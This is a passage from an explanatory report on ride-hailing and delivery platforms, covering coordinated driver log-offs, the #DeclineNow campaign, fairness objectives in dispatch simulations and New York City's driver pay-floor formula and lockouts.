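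A cap on surges can even make coordinated log-offs more stable. In the two-driver game, suppose there are two riders and each extra dollar puts off 3% of them. With a maximum surge of $10, drivers who both log off expect $14 each, but either could get $15 by staying on. With a maximum of $5, drivers who both log off expect $12.75 each, and either would get only $12.50 by staying on. The lower maximum puts off fewer riders, so a driver risks less by logging off. A cap also restricts the surges that reflect a real shortage and help prevent wild goose chases.

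Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, recommend a price floor. In their model, the platform adjusts its price gradually, and drivers log off when it falls to one level and return when it rises to a higher one. This cycle can be stable because a driver who returns before the others would face very long pickups. But they prove that when riders and drivers are dense enough, every stable cycle leaves drivers as a group worse off than the best steady price would.

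One of the paper's examples, converted to dollars, shows how drivers lose. Riders will pay up to $20 on top of the driver's costs, and the best steady price is $16. Drivers log off when the price reaches $6 and return when it reaches $18. More drivers arrive while the others are offline, so many come online at once, and the platform has to lower the price until there are enough riders for all of them. Drivers complete as many trips as they would at the steady price, but get $10.50 per trip on average, about a third less. Riders as a group benefit from the low prices, although no driver is online half the time.

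As a rule of thumb, Yu and colleagues suggest setting the floor at the price where twice as many riders request a trip as at the best steady price. In the example, this floor is $12. Drivers then have less reason to log off, because the price can't fall far enough to make waiting for the next peak worthwhile.

The simulated airport drivers gained from logging off, whereas the drivers in Yu and colleagues' study lose. One reason is that the airport fare never falls below $16, so drivers who log back on together can't push it lower. The baselines also differ. Yu and colleagues compare log-offs with the price that is best for riders and drivers combined, on a platform that takes no cut. The drivers at Reagan National compared log-offs with fares from which, they said, Uber took more than a third. They could have gained relative to those fares even if a better pricing system would have paid them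 more.

### Refusing orders under $7

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, DoorDash couriers in the Lehigh Valley in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one courier refused an order, DoorDash would offer it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, to raise pay by urging couriers to refuse any order that paid less than $7. Levy refused about 99% of orders. Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reports that the group had 40,000 members by April 2021, when DoorDash's minimum offer was $3.

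A courier who refuses a $4 order doesn't benefit, because the extra quarter goes to whoever gets the next offer. The tactic therefore works only if many people take part. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," said Josie Lindström, a former moderator who had suspended hundreds of members. The group suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, and Lindström eventually left because of the atmosphere. Amy Lee, a courier near Dallas who writes about gig work, objected to the bullying and to using one minimum across a country where costs and order volumes vary widely.

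VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes a small test that couriers ran. Those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour and 68 cents a mile, while those who were selective earned $21.15 an hour and $1.26 a mile. After subtracting the 57.5 cents a mile that #DeclineNow allowed for car costs, the first group made about $1.90 an hour and the second about $11.50.

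Each side of the test covered just over nine hours of work, so a few large tips could account for much of the gap. The test also doesn't show whether the campaign raised pay, because a courier who picks the best orders can earn more than one who takes everything even if refusals never change what DoorDash offers. To find out whether the campaign worked, a researcher would have to compare what DoorDash paid for similar orders in areas with many participants and areas with few.

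### Free-riding and oversupply

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, model the campaign mathematically. Orders arrive one at a time, and the platform offers each to a randomly chosen idle courier. Participants refuse until the pay reaches the threshold, and everyone else accepts whatever is offered. After each refusal, the pay goes up by a fixed increment and the platform picks an idle courier at random again. The number of refusals needed is

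$$Z = \frac{\text{threshold} - \text{base pay}}{\text{increment}} = \frac{\$7 - \$4}{\$0.25} = 12.$$

A participant delivers the order only if its first 13 offers all go to participants, who refuse the first 12 and accept the 13th. If a share $q$ of idle couriers are participants, the probability of this is $q^{13}$. That is 25% when nine in ten idle couriers take part, and about one in 8,000 when half do. With nine in ten taking part, a non-participant who takes the order gets $5.14 on average because of the earlier refusals. Sigg and colleagues call this free-riding, because these couriers benefit from the campaign without giving up any orders.

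How much participants lose to free-riders depends on the oversupply of couriers. In the paper's main simulations, one order arrives each minute and each delivery takes 30 minutes, so 30 couriers can handle every order. Each order costs the courier $3.60 in driving, which leaves 40 cents from a $4 order and $3.40 from a $7 one. With these settings, the model gives roughly the following hourly earnings after costs.

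| Couriers | Participants | Participant's earnings | Non-participant's earnings | Earnings if nobody refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | $6.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 40 | 20 | $3.60 | $2.80 | $0.60 |
| 100 | 50 | under $0.10 | $1.10 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 90 | $1.60 | $3.00 | $0.20 |

With 30 couriers, only one is idle when an order arrives, so that courier can keep refusing the order until it pays $7. With 100 couriers, if 50 join the campaign to refuse orders below $7, the other 50 can handle all the work and the participants earn almost nothing. If 90 of the 100 join, everyone earns much more than without the campaign, but each participant would earn even more by dropping out.

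Average earnings rise in every row, and Sigg and colleagues prove that they always do in this model, however many couriers there are and however few take part. They rise because the platform has the same orders delivered but pays more for some of them. In practice, a platform that pays more per order may raise its fees and lose customers, and better pay attracts more couriers. Similar adjustments wiped out most of what drivers first gained when Uber raised fares. More couriers would also increase oversupply, the condition in which participants do worst.

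The law professor Veena Dubal similarly told Bloomberg News that DoorDash can offer bonuses to new couriers who don't know about the campaign, and that these couriers take the orders participants refuse. Dubal also suggested that the shaming in the group may have contributed to any success it had, since people seldom stick to such an agreement when breaking it has no consequences.

Sigg and colleagues propose that participants work in shifts to reduce oversupply. If 90 of 100 couriers take part and divide into three shifts, 30 participants and 10 others are working at any time. Participants then earn about $4.60 an hour on shift, while non-participants still earn about $3.00, which gives couriers a reason to join. However, shifts make participants a smaller share of the couriers at work, so their refusals are less effective, and a group has to be large for the benefit to outweigh this. The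 simulation also has equal demand all day, whereas people order most meals around lunch and dinner, so some participants would have to work shifts with few orders.

Two other assumptions favour the participants. First, the model can offer an order again to the courier who has just refused it. The result for 30 couriers depends on this, but Levy and Kanelopoulos had seen refused orders go to someone else. Second, refusals take no time in the model. If each took 30 seconds, an order would wait six minutes before it paid $7, and some customers would cancel. However, participants do better in the model if the platform considers only the ten couriers nearest to the restaurant, because a smaller group is then enough to make joining worthwhile.

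### Other forms of coordination

Sigg and colleagues collected 30 cases in which people coordinated to influence an algorithm, from ride-hailing and delivery to music streaming and social media. Some groups only pool information. Uber drivers, for example, tell each other in group chats whether a surge area is worth driving to.

Others change what the software observes. Drivers for Amazon's delivery service, Flex, hung phones in trees and synced them with their own to get location-based offers. In China, couriers and restaurants placed artificial orders so the couriers could reach bonus targets. Workers at the delivery company Postmates protested for one day by accepting only "Blitz" offers. Outside gig work, a band earned money on Spotify by asking fans to play 31-second tracks of silence.

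The list shows how widely people have tried such tactics, but not how often or how successfully. Sigg and colleagues found the cases in forums, news articles and research papers, so attempts that failed quickly or stayed secret are probably missing. In most of the delivery and ride-hailing cases, workers exploit a fixed rule, such as a price increase after each refusal. Groups can also try to influence a learning system by changing what it learns from their data.

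### Collusion, fraud or bargaining

Economists who study log-offs usually call them collusion, Lyft spoke of fraud, and Sigg and colleagues use the term "algorithmic collective action". The choice of term affects how a platform may reasonably respond.

The word "collusion" fits in the sense that drivers who would otherwise compete agree to withhold their work to raise its price, as strikers do. American labour law protects employees who strike or bargain together, but the platforms classify drivers as independent contractors. Independent businesses that agree on a minimum price risk breaking competition law. Drivers are in an odd position because the platform sets their price. An individual driver can't bargain by naming a higher one, and the app did not even let Levy give low pay as the reason for refusing an order.

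Whether coordinated action is fraud depends on what the drivers tell the software. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection in Ride Hailing* (2025) uses "ride collusion" for trips that a driver and passenger record in the app but never take, so that the driver gets paid or earns a bonus. That is plainly fraud. The drivers at Reagan National made real trips, but riders paid extra because of a false shortage, since the drivers were sitting in the lot and intended to work within minutes. The phones in trees also gave the software false information.

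A courier who refuses a $4 order is honestly answering an offer that DoorDash says couriers are free to reject. Some #DeclineNow participants would take $5 and are holding out for $7, but negotiators often conceal the lowest price they would accept. #DeclineNow is therefore closer to bargaining than the airport log-offs, though both depend on a group withholding work.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether drivers are coordinating. In June 2025, baseball fans in Philadelphia complained that they couldn't get an Uber home from the stadium. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly Uber drivers share why it’s become so hard* (2025) describes a driver who waited two hours and refused several trips at about $15 before accepting one for $24. The passenger reported paying more than $50. Drivers said that some colleagues kept refusing trips in the hope of pushing prices up, but that most were waiting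 for a trip worth taking. A record of refused offers would look much the same in both cases.

### Who pays

When drivers create a surge, riders are harmed most directly because they either pay higher fares or give up on the trip. The platform may gain. If it keeps 25% of a fare that rises from $10 to $20, its share goes from $2.50 to $5. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (Tripathy, Bai and Heese, 2023) finds that a platform can benefit from log-offs when riders keep requesting trips at the higher price. *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) uses another model and finds substantial harm to both the platform and customers, especially where potential demand is large and few drivers are nearby to meet it.

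DoorDash customers have already placed their order when couriers start refusing it, so the company covers the increase in courier pay at first. Customers wait longer, and their food may get cold. They also pay more if DoorDash later raises its fees.

Coordinated action can also hurt other workers. A driver may cross town for a surge that ends when 100 phones come back on. If Amazon has a fixed number of deliveries to offer, each delivery a driver gets through a phone in a tree leaves one fewer for other drivers. #DeclineNow instead helps outsiders, who get better-paid orders while participants sit idle.

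### How the platforms responded

DoorDash made it harder or more costly for couriers to be selective. In November 2019, a month after #DeclineNow began, it told couriers that offers would show only a guaranteed minimum, leaving out part of some tips. An order offered at $13 might pay $20. The company said this would be fairer because more couriers would get a chance at valuable orders. Many couriers saw the change as an attempt to stop them from choosing, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign prompted it. Some installed an old version of the app that still showed the full amount.

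DoorDash also gave "Top Dasher" status to couriers who accepted at least 70% of offers and met other targets. As of VICE's report, the status let them work even when the app was limiting the number of couriers. A courier who refused most orders therefore risked losing working time as well as the refused orders.

In Philadelphia, after the Inquirer reported on the fans' complaints, Uber raised a surcharge on trips from the stadium from $5 to $10 for the rest of the season and said all of it would go to drivers. Sergio Avedian, a driver who writes about the industry, expected riders to pay for the increase, with a $50 trip going up to $55.

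Tripathy and colleagues analyse two ways to stop drivers from logging off together to create a shortage. The platform can pay a bonus that removes the gain from doing so, or it can lock drivers out for a set time after they log off, so they miss the surge. The lockout costs the platform nothing directly, but it would also penalise drivers who log off for a toilet break, or to avoid trips until they are back in an area they know. Bai and colleagues favour pay rules under which drivers' total earnings always rise when more of them are available. They advise platforms to assume that all drivers may coordinate, because ignoring widespread coordination can be expensive in their model, while unnecessary precautions cost little.

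Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, note that studies of log-offs assume drivers know the surge rule. Platforms in the European Union are becoming less able to keep that rule secret. An EU directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, including those on pay, and how workers' own behaviour affects those decisions.

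## Simulations of objectives that share earnings more evenly

Drivers who log off together try to raise pay for the whole group. Dispatch also affects how pay is divided within the group, and the division can be very uneven even when everyone works equally hard. Bokányi and Hannák (2019) showed this in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* by simulating identical drivers.

### Identical drivers, unequal earnings

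The simulated city is a square grid where most trips start and end near the centre. Every taxi moves at the same speed and works a 40-hour week. The software sends each rider the nearest free taxi within a kilometre. Riders who don't get one within five minutes give up. After a drop-off, the driver waits there for the next request.

Bokányi and Hannák measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. Three drivers who earn $60, $90 and $150 have a Gini of 0.2. Whole countries, where people do many different jobs, typically have a Gini between 0.2 and 0.4. When demand was low, the Gini among the simulated drivers was 0.18 with five taxis per square kilometre and 0.45 with 25. When riders requested 60% of the distance that the taxis could drive, it fell to 0.01 however many taxis there were.

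The differences come from where a driver's trips end. If one driver drops a rider downtown and another drops one in a suburb, the next downtown request goes to the first driver, whose new trip will probably end downtown as well. The second driver has to wait for a rare suburban request. When demand is high, the downtown drivers are busy, so the software assigns requests to drivers further out and the stranded driver gets work again. More drivers get stranded when riders mostly travel outwards, as they do in the evening. In the simulation with that travel pattern, the Gini coefficient was still 0.38 at the demand level that had almost eliminated inequality in the basic version.

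Bokányi and Hannák acknowledge that luck would even out in their model if it ran for long enough, but they chose a week because drivers have regular bills and may work unsafe hours after a bad few days.

The proposed remedy was to send the driver within a kilometre who had earned the least so far. This narrowed the range of earnings in every simulated version of the city without lowering the average. Where riders travelled outwards, average earnings rose, because the lowest-earning drivers were often stranded and the rule put them back to work.

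A recent simulation supports this explanation. *RideSkill* (2026) tested a preference for equal earnings with fleets of 800 to 1,200 vehicles in the early evening. The preference reduced inequality while barely affecting overall performance, but it helped less when the software was also moving idle vehicles to busy areas. Idle vehicles tend to be the ones that have earned least, so moving them had already evened out earnings. Some of the inequality in these simulations therefore comes from badly placed cars, and a platform could reduce it by moving them, without deciding who deserves the next trip.

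### Four objectives and three drivers

Where inequality remains, the designer has to put a concern for it into the objective. Let $h_i$ be what driver $i$ has earned so far, $w_i$ what the driver would earn from the next match, and $T_i$ the hours the driver has been active. Researchers have mostly used versions of these four objectives:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Highest total earnings | $\max \sum_i (h_i + w_i)$ |
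| Highest earnings for the lowest earner | $\max\, \min_i\, (h_i + w_i)$ |
| Equal earnings per active hour | $\min \sum_{i,j} \left\lvert \frac{h_i + w_i}{T_i} - \frac{h_j + w_j}{T_j} \right\rvert$ |
| Total earnings minus a penalty for spread | $\max \sum_i (h_i + w_i) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i + w_i)$ |

In an invented example, one rider requests a trip and three drivers are free. By the end of the trip, Dana will have been active for 3 hours, Eli for 8 and Fay for 5. So far Dana has earned $60, Eli $96 and Fay $110. Fay is closest to the rider, so the trip is worth $20 to her after the cost of the pickup, compared with $16 to Eli and $14 to Dana.

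| Trip goes to | Earnings, Dana / Eli / Fay | Total | Lowest | Per hour, Dana / Eli / Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $74 / $96 / $110 | $280 | $74 | $24.67 / $12 / $22 |
| Eli | $60 / $112 / $110 | $282 | $60 | $20 / $14 / $22 |
| Fay | $60 / $96 / $130 | $286 | $60 | $20 / $12 / $26 |

Fay gets the trip if the software maximises total earnings, Dana if it maximises the lowest earnings, and Eli if it equalises hourly earnings. Under the fourth objective, Fay gets the trip if $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty, is below about 0.01, and Dana gets it if $\lambda$ is higher. Such a small weight is enough to change the result because variance is measured in squared dollars.

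A designer can also set a minimum for drivers' earnings. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing* (Lesmana, Zhang and Bei, 2019) starts from the assignment with the highest total and changes it only until the lowest earner reaches a chosen share of the best possible minimum, which is the most the lowest earner could make under any assignment. In the example, the best possible minimum is $74. If the chosen share is 80%, the lowest earner needs $59.20 and Fay can keep the trip. At 90%, the lowest earner needs $66.60, so Dana gets the trip.

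In *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms*, Nanda, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead use a randomised method. Their software computes one plan that maximises profit and another that maximises fairness to riders, then follows the first with probability $\alpha$ and the second with probability $\beta$. They measure fairness as the share of requests served for whichever type of rider and route the platform serves worst.

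### What more equal earnings cost

*Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed estimates of the trade-offs. It uses a month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips. The company always sent the nearest free taxi, and the lower-earning half of the drivers got 28% of the income. Part of that gap arose because some drivers worked fewer hours, but hourly earnings were unequal too.

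Sühr and colleagues replayed the same requests under other dispatch rules. They measured a driver's earnings as kilometres driven with a passenger minus kilometres driven to pickups. They measured inequality with an index that is zero when all drivers earn the same. The changes below are relative to a rule that sends the nearest taxi.

| Rule | Drivers' total earnings | Inequality of total earnings | Inequality of hourly earnings | Total pickup distance |
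|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earner chooses first | −41.2% | −99.6% | −21.3% | +190.1% |
| Lowest hourly earner chooses first | −41.9% | −69.1% | −96.9% | +193.5% |
| Minimise gaps in total earnings | +0.3% | −13.1% | −6.6% | −1.3% |
| Minimise gaps in hourly earnings | −2.7% | +135.4% | +444.1% | +12.8% |
| Minimise pickup distance only | +1.0% | +1.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |

Letting the lowest earner choose first nearly eliminated inequality in total earnings, but drivers as a group earned much less. The median distance to a pickup rose from 1.0 to 3.9 kilometres, which at 30 kilometres an hour takes about eight minutes instead of two. Bokányi and Hannák's similar rule avoided such a large loss because it considered only drivers within a kilometre of the rider. Letting the lowest earner choose first also meant that drivers who worked more earned less per hour, because it equalised earnings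 over the month.

Minimising gaps in total earnings slightly raised drivers' earnings and shortened riders' pickups. The last rule in the table, which ignores equality between drivers, did better still on both measures because it also matched riders in batches. Compared with that rule, minimising the gaps reduced inequality by about 14% and left drivers and riders only modestly worse off, with earnings 0.7% lower and pickups 3.4% longer.

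The hourly version failed because its formula added up how far each driver was below the highest hourly earnings anyone had ever reached. A $20 trip raises the average of someone who has worked one hour by $20 an hour, but that of someone who has worked 100 hours by only 20 cents. Giving trips to newcomers therefore reduced the sum fastest, and the longest-serving drivers ended up with almost nothing. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently free. The target is then low enough for newcomers to reach, after which trips go to other drivers.

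Lesmana and colleagues prove a limit on how much a guaranteed minimum can cost. If the software must give the lowest earner a share $\lambda$ of the best possible minimum, it can always find an assignment with total earnings of at least

$$\frac{2}{2+\lambda}\,(E^* - n\Delta).$$

Here $E^*$ is the highest possible total, $n$ is the number of vehicles, and $\Delta$ is the most that the value of one trip can differ between drivers because of pickup time. If we ignore the last term, making the lowest driver's earnings as high as possible reduces the total by at most a third. In a test designed to produce large losses, using Manhattan taxi requests from May 2013, the total fell by less than 6%, while the lowest earnings of any driver rose more than sixfold.

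That 6% is a share of all earnings, including what the simulation assumed drivers had made before the test. If drivers start with $900 and the new trips bring in $70 instead of $100, the total falls by only 3%, although the new trips earn 30% less. Lesmana and colleagues avoided this problem in a longer, two-hour test by starting 2,000 vehicles with no earnings, and the loss was negligible. However, they first removed up to 4% of requests because those trips ended in places with few pickups, where a car could get stuck. A real platform has to serve those riders, and stranded cars caused the unequal earnings in Bokányi and Hannák's city.

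Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, got less encouraging results for drivers. They simulated shared rides with New York taxi data, and one of their objectives was drivers' total income minus a penalty for variance in income between drivers. With 200 drivers, the penalty narrowed the spread by lowering all drivers' earnings. The lowest earners made no more under any of the paper's objectives than when the software simply served as many requests as possible.

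Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from total earnings can favour a result that leaves every driver worse off. If three drivers earn $80, $100 and $120, the total is $300 and the variance is about 267. If they all earn $75, the total is $225 and the variance is zero. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the first result scores about 33 and the second 225, so the software would select the second, in which every driver earns less than the lowest-paid driver in the first. Maximising the lowest earnings can't lead to this choice, because the lowest earnings are $80 in the first result and $75 in the second.

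The penalty sometimes helped riders. With only 50 drivers, it made the software favour short, cheap trips, so more people got a ride, including in the worst-served neighbourhood.

Raman and colleagues also tried redistributing income without changing dispatch. Each driver keeps most of the day's income and puts the rest into a pool, which goes to drivers who earned less than they contributed. They measure a driver's contribution by the Shapley value, which is the average amount the driver adds to total income over every order in which drivers could join. Suppose one rider pays $10 and another $5. Drivers 1 and 2 can reach the first rider, and drivers 2 and 3 can reach the second. Only two drivers are needed, so one will earn nothing from trips, but the Shapley values are $5.83, $5.83 and $3.33, which give that driver some credit for having been available. (The paper lists $5 for driver 1,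 but the value calculated from its incomes is $5.83.)

When drivers kept 90% of their income and pooled the rest, doubling a driver's contribution raised that driver's pay by 80% on average, so drivers still had a reason to work harder. Pooling doesn't lengthen anyone's wait, because it doesn't change the matches.

The trade-offs are harder to judge in the work that mixes two plans. When the two plans are equally likely to be used, Nanda and colleagues' method guarantees only about 18% of the best possible profit and 18% of the best possible fairness. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020), which applies a similar method to drivers' incomes, guarantees shares that add up to 46%. Both methods did better than their guarantees on real trip data. But the New York records that Nanda and colleagues used don't include race, so the researchers assigned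 it to riders and drivers at random and made up the rates at which drivers accept each group. Their test shows that the method works as designed, but not how much discrimination it would offset in New York.

### What to equalise, and for whom

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) simulates 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan and treats drivers as equal when they have had the same number of trips. By that measure, a driver who made $80 from ten short rides would be equal to one who made $400 from ten airport runs. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) compares incomes instead, and one version of its method helps only drivers with below-average incomes.

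*LLM-ODDR* (2025) also favours drivers with low past earnings. If a platform compares total earnings, someone who has driven for two hours gets priority over someone who has driven all day. Comparing hourly earnings avoids this, but then the designer has to decide whether standby time counts, as in the audit of British drivers' pay.

How equal drivers' earnings are also depends on the period measured. If two drivers take turns earning $50 and $150 a day, their pay is unequal each day but equal over any two consecutive days. Sühr and colleagues prefer to measure over weeks or months because the software can then make up for a driver's bad day later, when doing so involves less of a trade-off. A driver who quits before then never gets the money, and in their simulation the earnings of drivers who left early did stay behind those of others.

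Fairness to riders can conflict with drivers' preferences, because the places that need more cars may be far from where drivers like to work. Jusup and Zhang (2025), in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, simulated ride-hailing in Shenzhen with a requirement to keep cars available across the city. *HCRide* (2025) maximises fairness to riders while limiting how far dispatch goes against drivers' preferences. Raman and colleagues call the choice of a definition of fairness "morally-laden" and want the people affected to take part in it. These simulations can show what would be lost under each definition, but not which one to choose.

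### When drivers respond to the new rule

The cost estimates also depend on drivers behaving as they did before. Bokányi and Hannák's simulated drivers work 40 hours however little they earn. In Nanda and colleagues' model, drivers may refuse a trip, but only with a probability fixed in advance. Sühr and colleagues say they did not study behaviour and that real drivers might decline some of the new matches.

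In an invented example, a platform has 110 drivers who all live in a suburb. Trips there pay a total of $300 an hour, and trips downtown pay $1,800. Drivers in each place share the work equally, but working downtown costs each driver an extra $5 an hour in fuel and parking. At first, 90 drivers work downtown for $20 an hour and 20 stay in the suburb for $15. After the extra costs, the downtown drivers also make $15, so nobody has a reason to move.

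The platform's records show only a gap of $5 an hour, and it decides to close the gap by topping up everyone to $20.

| | Drivers downtown | Drivers in the suburb | Cost of top-ups per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 90 | 20 | $100 |
| Drivers change where they wait | 72 | 38 | $460 |
| 40 more people log on | 72 | 78 | $1,260 |

A driver can now get $20 without leaving the suburb, so going downtown is worthwhile only if it pays $25. Eighteen drivers stay in the suburb, which leaves 72 downtown to share the $1,800. The higher pay then attracts 40 people who would not drive for $15 but will for $20, and they wait in the suburb too. All drivers are better off than before, but the top-ups cost more than twelve times the original estimate. Downtown has a fifth fewer drivers, so riders there probably wait longer.

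Giving low earners priority in dispatch creates incentives similar to those created by giving them money. Drivers lose less by waiting somewhere quiet if the wait moves them up the list. They also risk less by refusing an $8 trip if they will still be first in line for a $40 one, like a driver at the front of an airport queue. And a driver who keeps Uber open while taking mostly Lyft trips would have low Uber earnings and so be offered Uber trips first.

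Simulations can include some of these decisions. In *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025), Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues modelled Amsterdam with two competing platforms, 2,000 travellers and 200 potential drivers. Each day, the potential drivers chose between driving for a platform and another job that paid €12 an hour. Without an earnings guarantee, 85 of them drove and earned an average of €12.50. When the platforms had to top up everyone's earnings to €12, as under a legal pay floor, 166 drove and the average fell to €12.20.

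Earnings became more equal. They had ranged from about €3 to €21 an hour, and now most drivers earned close to €12, and 82% of them needed a top-up. Riders' average wait fell from 3.5 minutes to 2.4. But each platform went from making about €220 a day to losing €620. When the platforms could lock out their less active drivers, only 65 kept working. They earned €14.20 an hour, and riders waited 3.9 minutes. A simulation that fixed the number of drivers at 85 would not have shown most of these effects.

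The model probably exaggerates how many people would sign up, because all 200 have the same alternative. A €12 guarantee removes the risk of driving for all of them at once, whereas real drivers' alternatives vary, so they would respond more gradually. The platforms in the model also cut fares after the guarantee, so the top-up alone did not cause every change.

Real drivers respond to guarantees, as they did when Lyft promised them 70% of rider payments. Li and colleagues found that drivers who had fallen below 70% in at least one earlier week increased their hours by 41.7%, compared with 30.7% for those who had always been above it. The share of drivers' trips that began in high-demand areas also rose by 17%, and the share in peak hours by 7%.

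Unlike the drivers in the invented example, who moved away from the busy areas, these drivers moved towards them. Li and colleagues attribute the shift to the new fare information. The form of the guarantee may also have helped, because 70% of a larger sum is more money, whereas a flat hourly top-up pays the same wherever a driver waits.

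## Pay floors and court rulings as tests

Lyft set the terms of its 70% guarantee itself. When a government imposes a pay floor, the company looks for the prices, pay and access rules that suit it best within that limit. Pay per trip can rise as the law intends while the company changes something else that matters just as much to workers. New York City was the first place in the United States to set a pay floor for ride-hailing drivers.

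### The New York formula

In 2018, economists hired by the city's regulator found that 85% of drivers for the largest ride-hailing companies earned less than the equivalent of the $15 minimum wage. For a contractor, who pays extra payroll tax and gets no paid leave, they put that equivalent at $17.22 an hour after expenses. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2018) set a minimum for each trip, in force from February 2019:

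$$\text{minimum pay} = \frac{\$0.631 \times \text{miles}}{u} + \frac{\$0.287 \times \text{minutes}}{u}.$$

The rate per mile covers the car's costs and the rate per minute covers the driver's time. Miles and minutes count only while a passenger is on board. Utilisation, $u$, is the time drivers spend carrying passengers divided by the total time they spend waiting for a trip, driving to a pickup or carrying passengers. Dividing by $u$ raises the pay for each trip to make up for the time drivers spend without a passenger.

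The commission's own example is a trip of 7.5 miles that takes 30 minutes. Before the division, it is worth $13.34.

| Utilisation | Minimum pay for the trip | Such trips per hour | Driver's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | $23.00 | 1.16 | $26.68 |
| 70% | $19.06 | 1.40 | $26.68 |

Busier drivers get less per trip but make more trips, so their hourly pay stays the same. The company benefits from keeping them busy because each trip then costs it less. The economists expected companies to do this mainly by recruiting fewer drivers. Companies could also line up a driver's next rider early or promote shared rides.

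Companies instead kept recruiting, and shared rides fell by about 95%, according to the commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025). The pandemic must account for some of that drop. The incentive was also weaker than planned. The city had intended to give each company its own utilisation rate, but it continued to use a single rate for the whole industry (*Notice of Promulgation of Rules*, 2021), so if Uber kept its drivers busier, Lyft benefited too.

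By 2024 the formula also contained a threshold. The commission divided by 58% as long as the industry's actual utilisation over the calendar year was at least 53%. If utilisation was lower, the commission would use the actual figure instead for the following year. Utilisation of 53.0% in 2024 would have left the sample trip's minimum of about $27.69 unchanged apart from inflation, while 52.9% would have raised it to about $30.36. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point could therefore raise the minimum for every trip in the city by almost 10%.

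### Locking drivers out

A company with utilisation just below 53% can reach that figure without carrying any more passengers. Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and have passengers for 520 of them, a utilisation of 52%. If the company blocks drivers from the app for 19 of the idle hours, utilisation rises to 520/981, or 53%. The drivers still spend those 19 hours in their cars waiting for work, but the hours are no longer counted.

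*Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces*, a mathematical study of New York's rule, had argued that companies might respond by reducing drivers' flexibility. Uber began doing so in May 2024 by blocking drivers mid-shift, and Lyft followed. Some drivers said their pay fell by as much as half, according to Bloomberg's *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024).

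Only the driver and the company can see a lockout, so Bloomberg's reporters asked drivers to send screenshots over WhatsApp, as GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts* describes. In three weeks of August and September, nearly 900 drivers, about 1% of those registered, sent more than 7,300 screenshots. Lockouts occurred at nearly every hour of the day. Uber locked drivers out 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access.

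The reporters also recorded surge prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes and found that more than 430 lockouts took place near a surge. Surge prices rose after nearly half of these lockouts, but that doesn't show that the lockouts raised them, since many surges would have grown anyway. It is more telling that companies locked drivers out near a surge at all, because they publicly explained the lockouts as a response to low demand.

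Drivers who send screenshots to a reporter are likely to have a grievance, so this evidence can't establish what the average driver lost. Neither can a survey by the Independent Drivers Guild, a union that was campaigning on the issue. More than 5,000 drivers replied, and 67% reported losing at least $5,000 between late May and early December, according to West Hawaii Today's *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law* (2024).

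Uber argued that the rule forced it either to restrict access at quiet times or to remove drivers altogether. It said drivers took home more money, spent more time online and completed more trips during the lockouts than a year earlier. The city's own data showed higher pay for full-time drivers in every month from May to October. Lyft said it had started lockouts only after Uber did, and blamed the city's pay system. Drivers shut out of one app open the other, which then has more idle drivers and lower utilisation. This pushes the second company towards lockouts too.

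The two sets of figures are compatible. The city had raised pay per trip by 3.49% early in the year, which would lift earnings even without lockouts, and an average for full-time drivers leaves out those whose hours the lockouts cut to part-time. Drivers who stay online also face less competition. In Ghasemi and colleagues' simulation of Amsterdam, lockouts raised hourly earnings for the drivers who kept their access. The simulated platforms could also keep fares higher, because they no longer needed low fares to discourage new drivers from joining.

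I find the claim of having no choice harder to accept.

A spokesman for the commission pointed out that the rule did not require lockouts, and Michael Reich, an economist who helped the city design the formula, called them an effort to "game the formula". Freezing recruitment would also have raised utilisation, but it would have left the companies with fewer drivers at peak times. Lockouts let them keep a large pool of drivers without counting the drivers' idle hours.

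On July 31, 2024, New York City dropped a threat of new pay rules in return for fewer driver lockouts by Uber and Lyft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). Uber ended its lockouts in early September, while Lyft continued for months. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, opened an investigation into whether the two companies had illegally coordinated to limit drivers' pay.

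### A fixed rate, and the next dispute

The commission rewrote the formula in 2025. The formula now divides the rate per minute by a fixed 53.3%, the industry's utilisation in the last 12 months before the 2024 lockouts. The commission changes that figure only after a public rulemaking. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting their access to the app on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, except in cases such as misconduct. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

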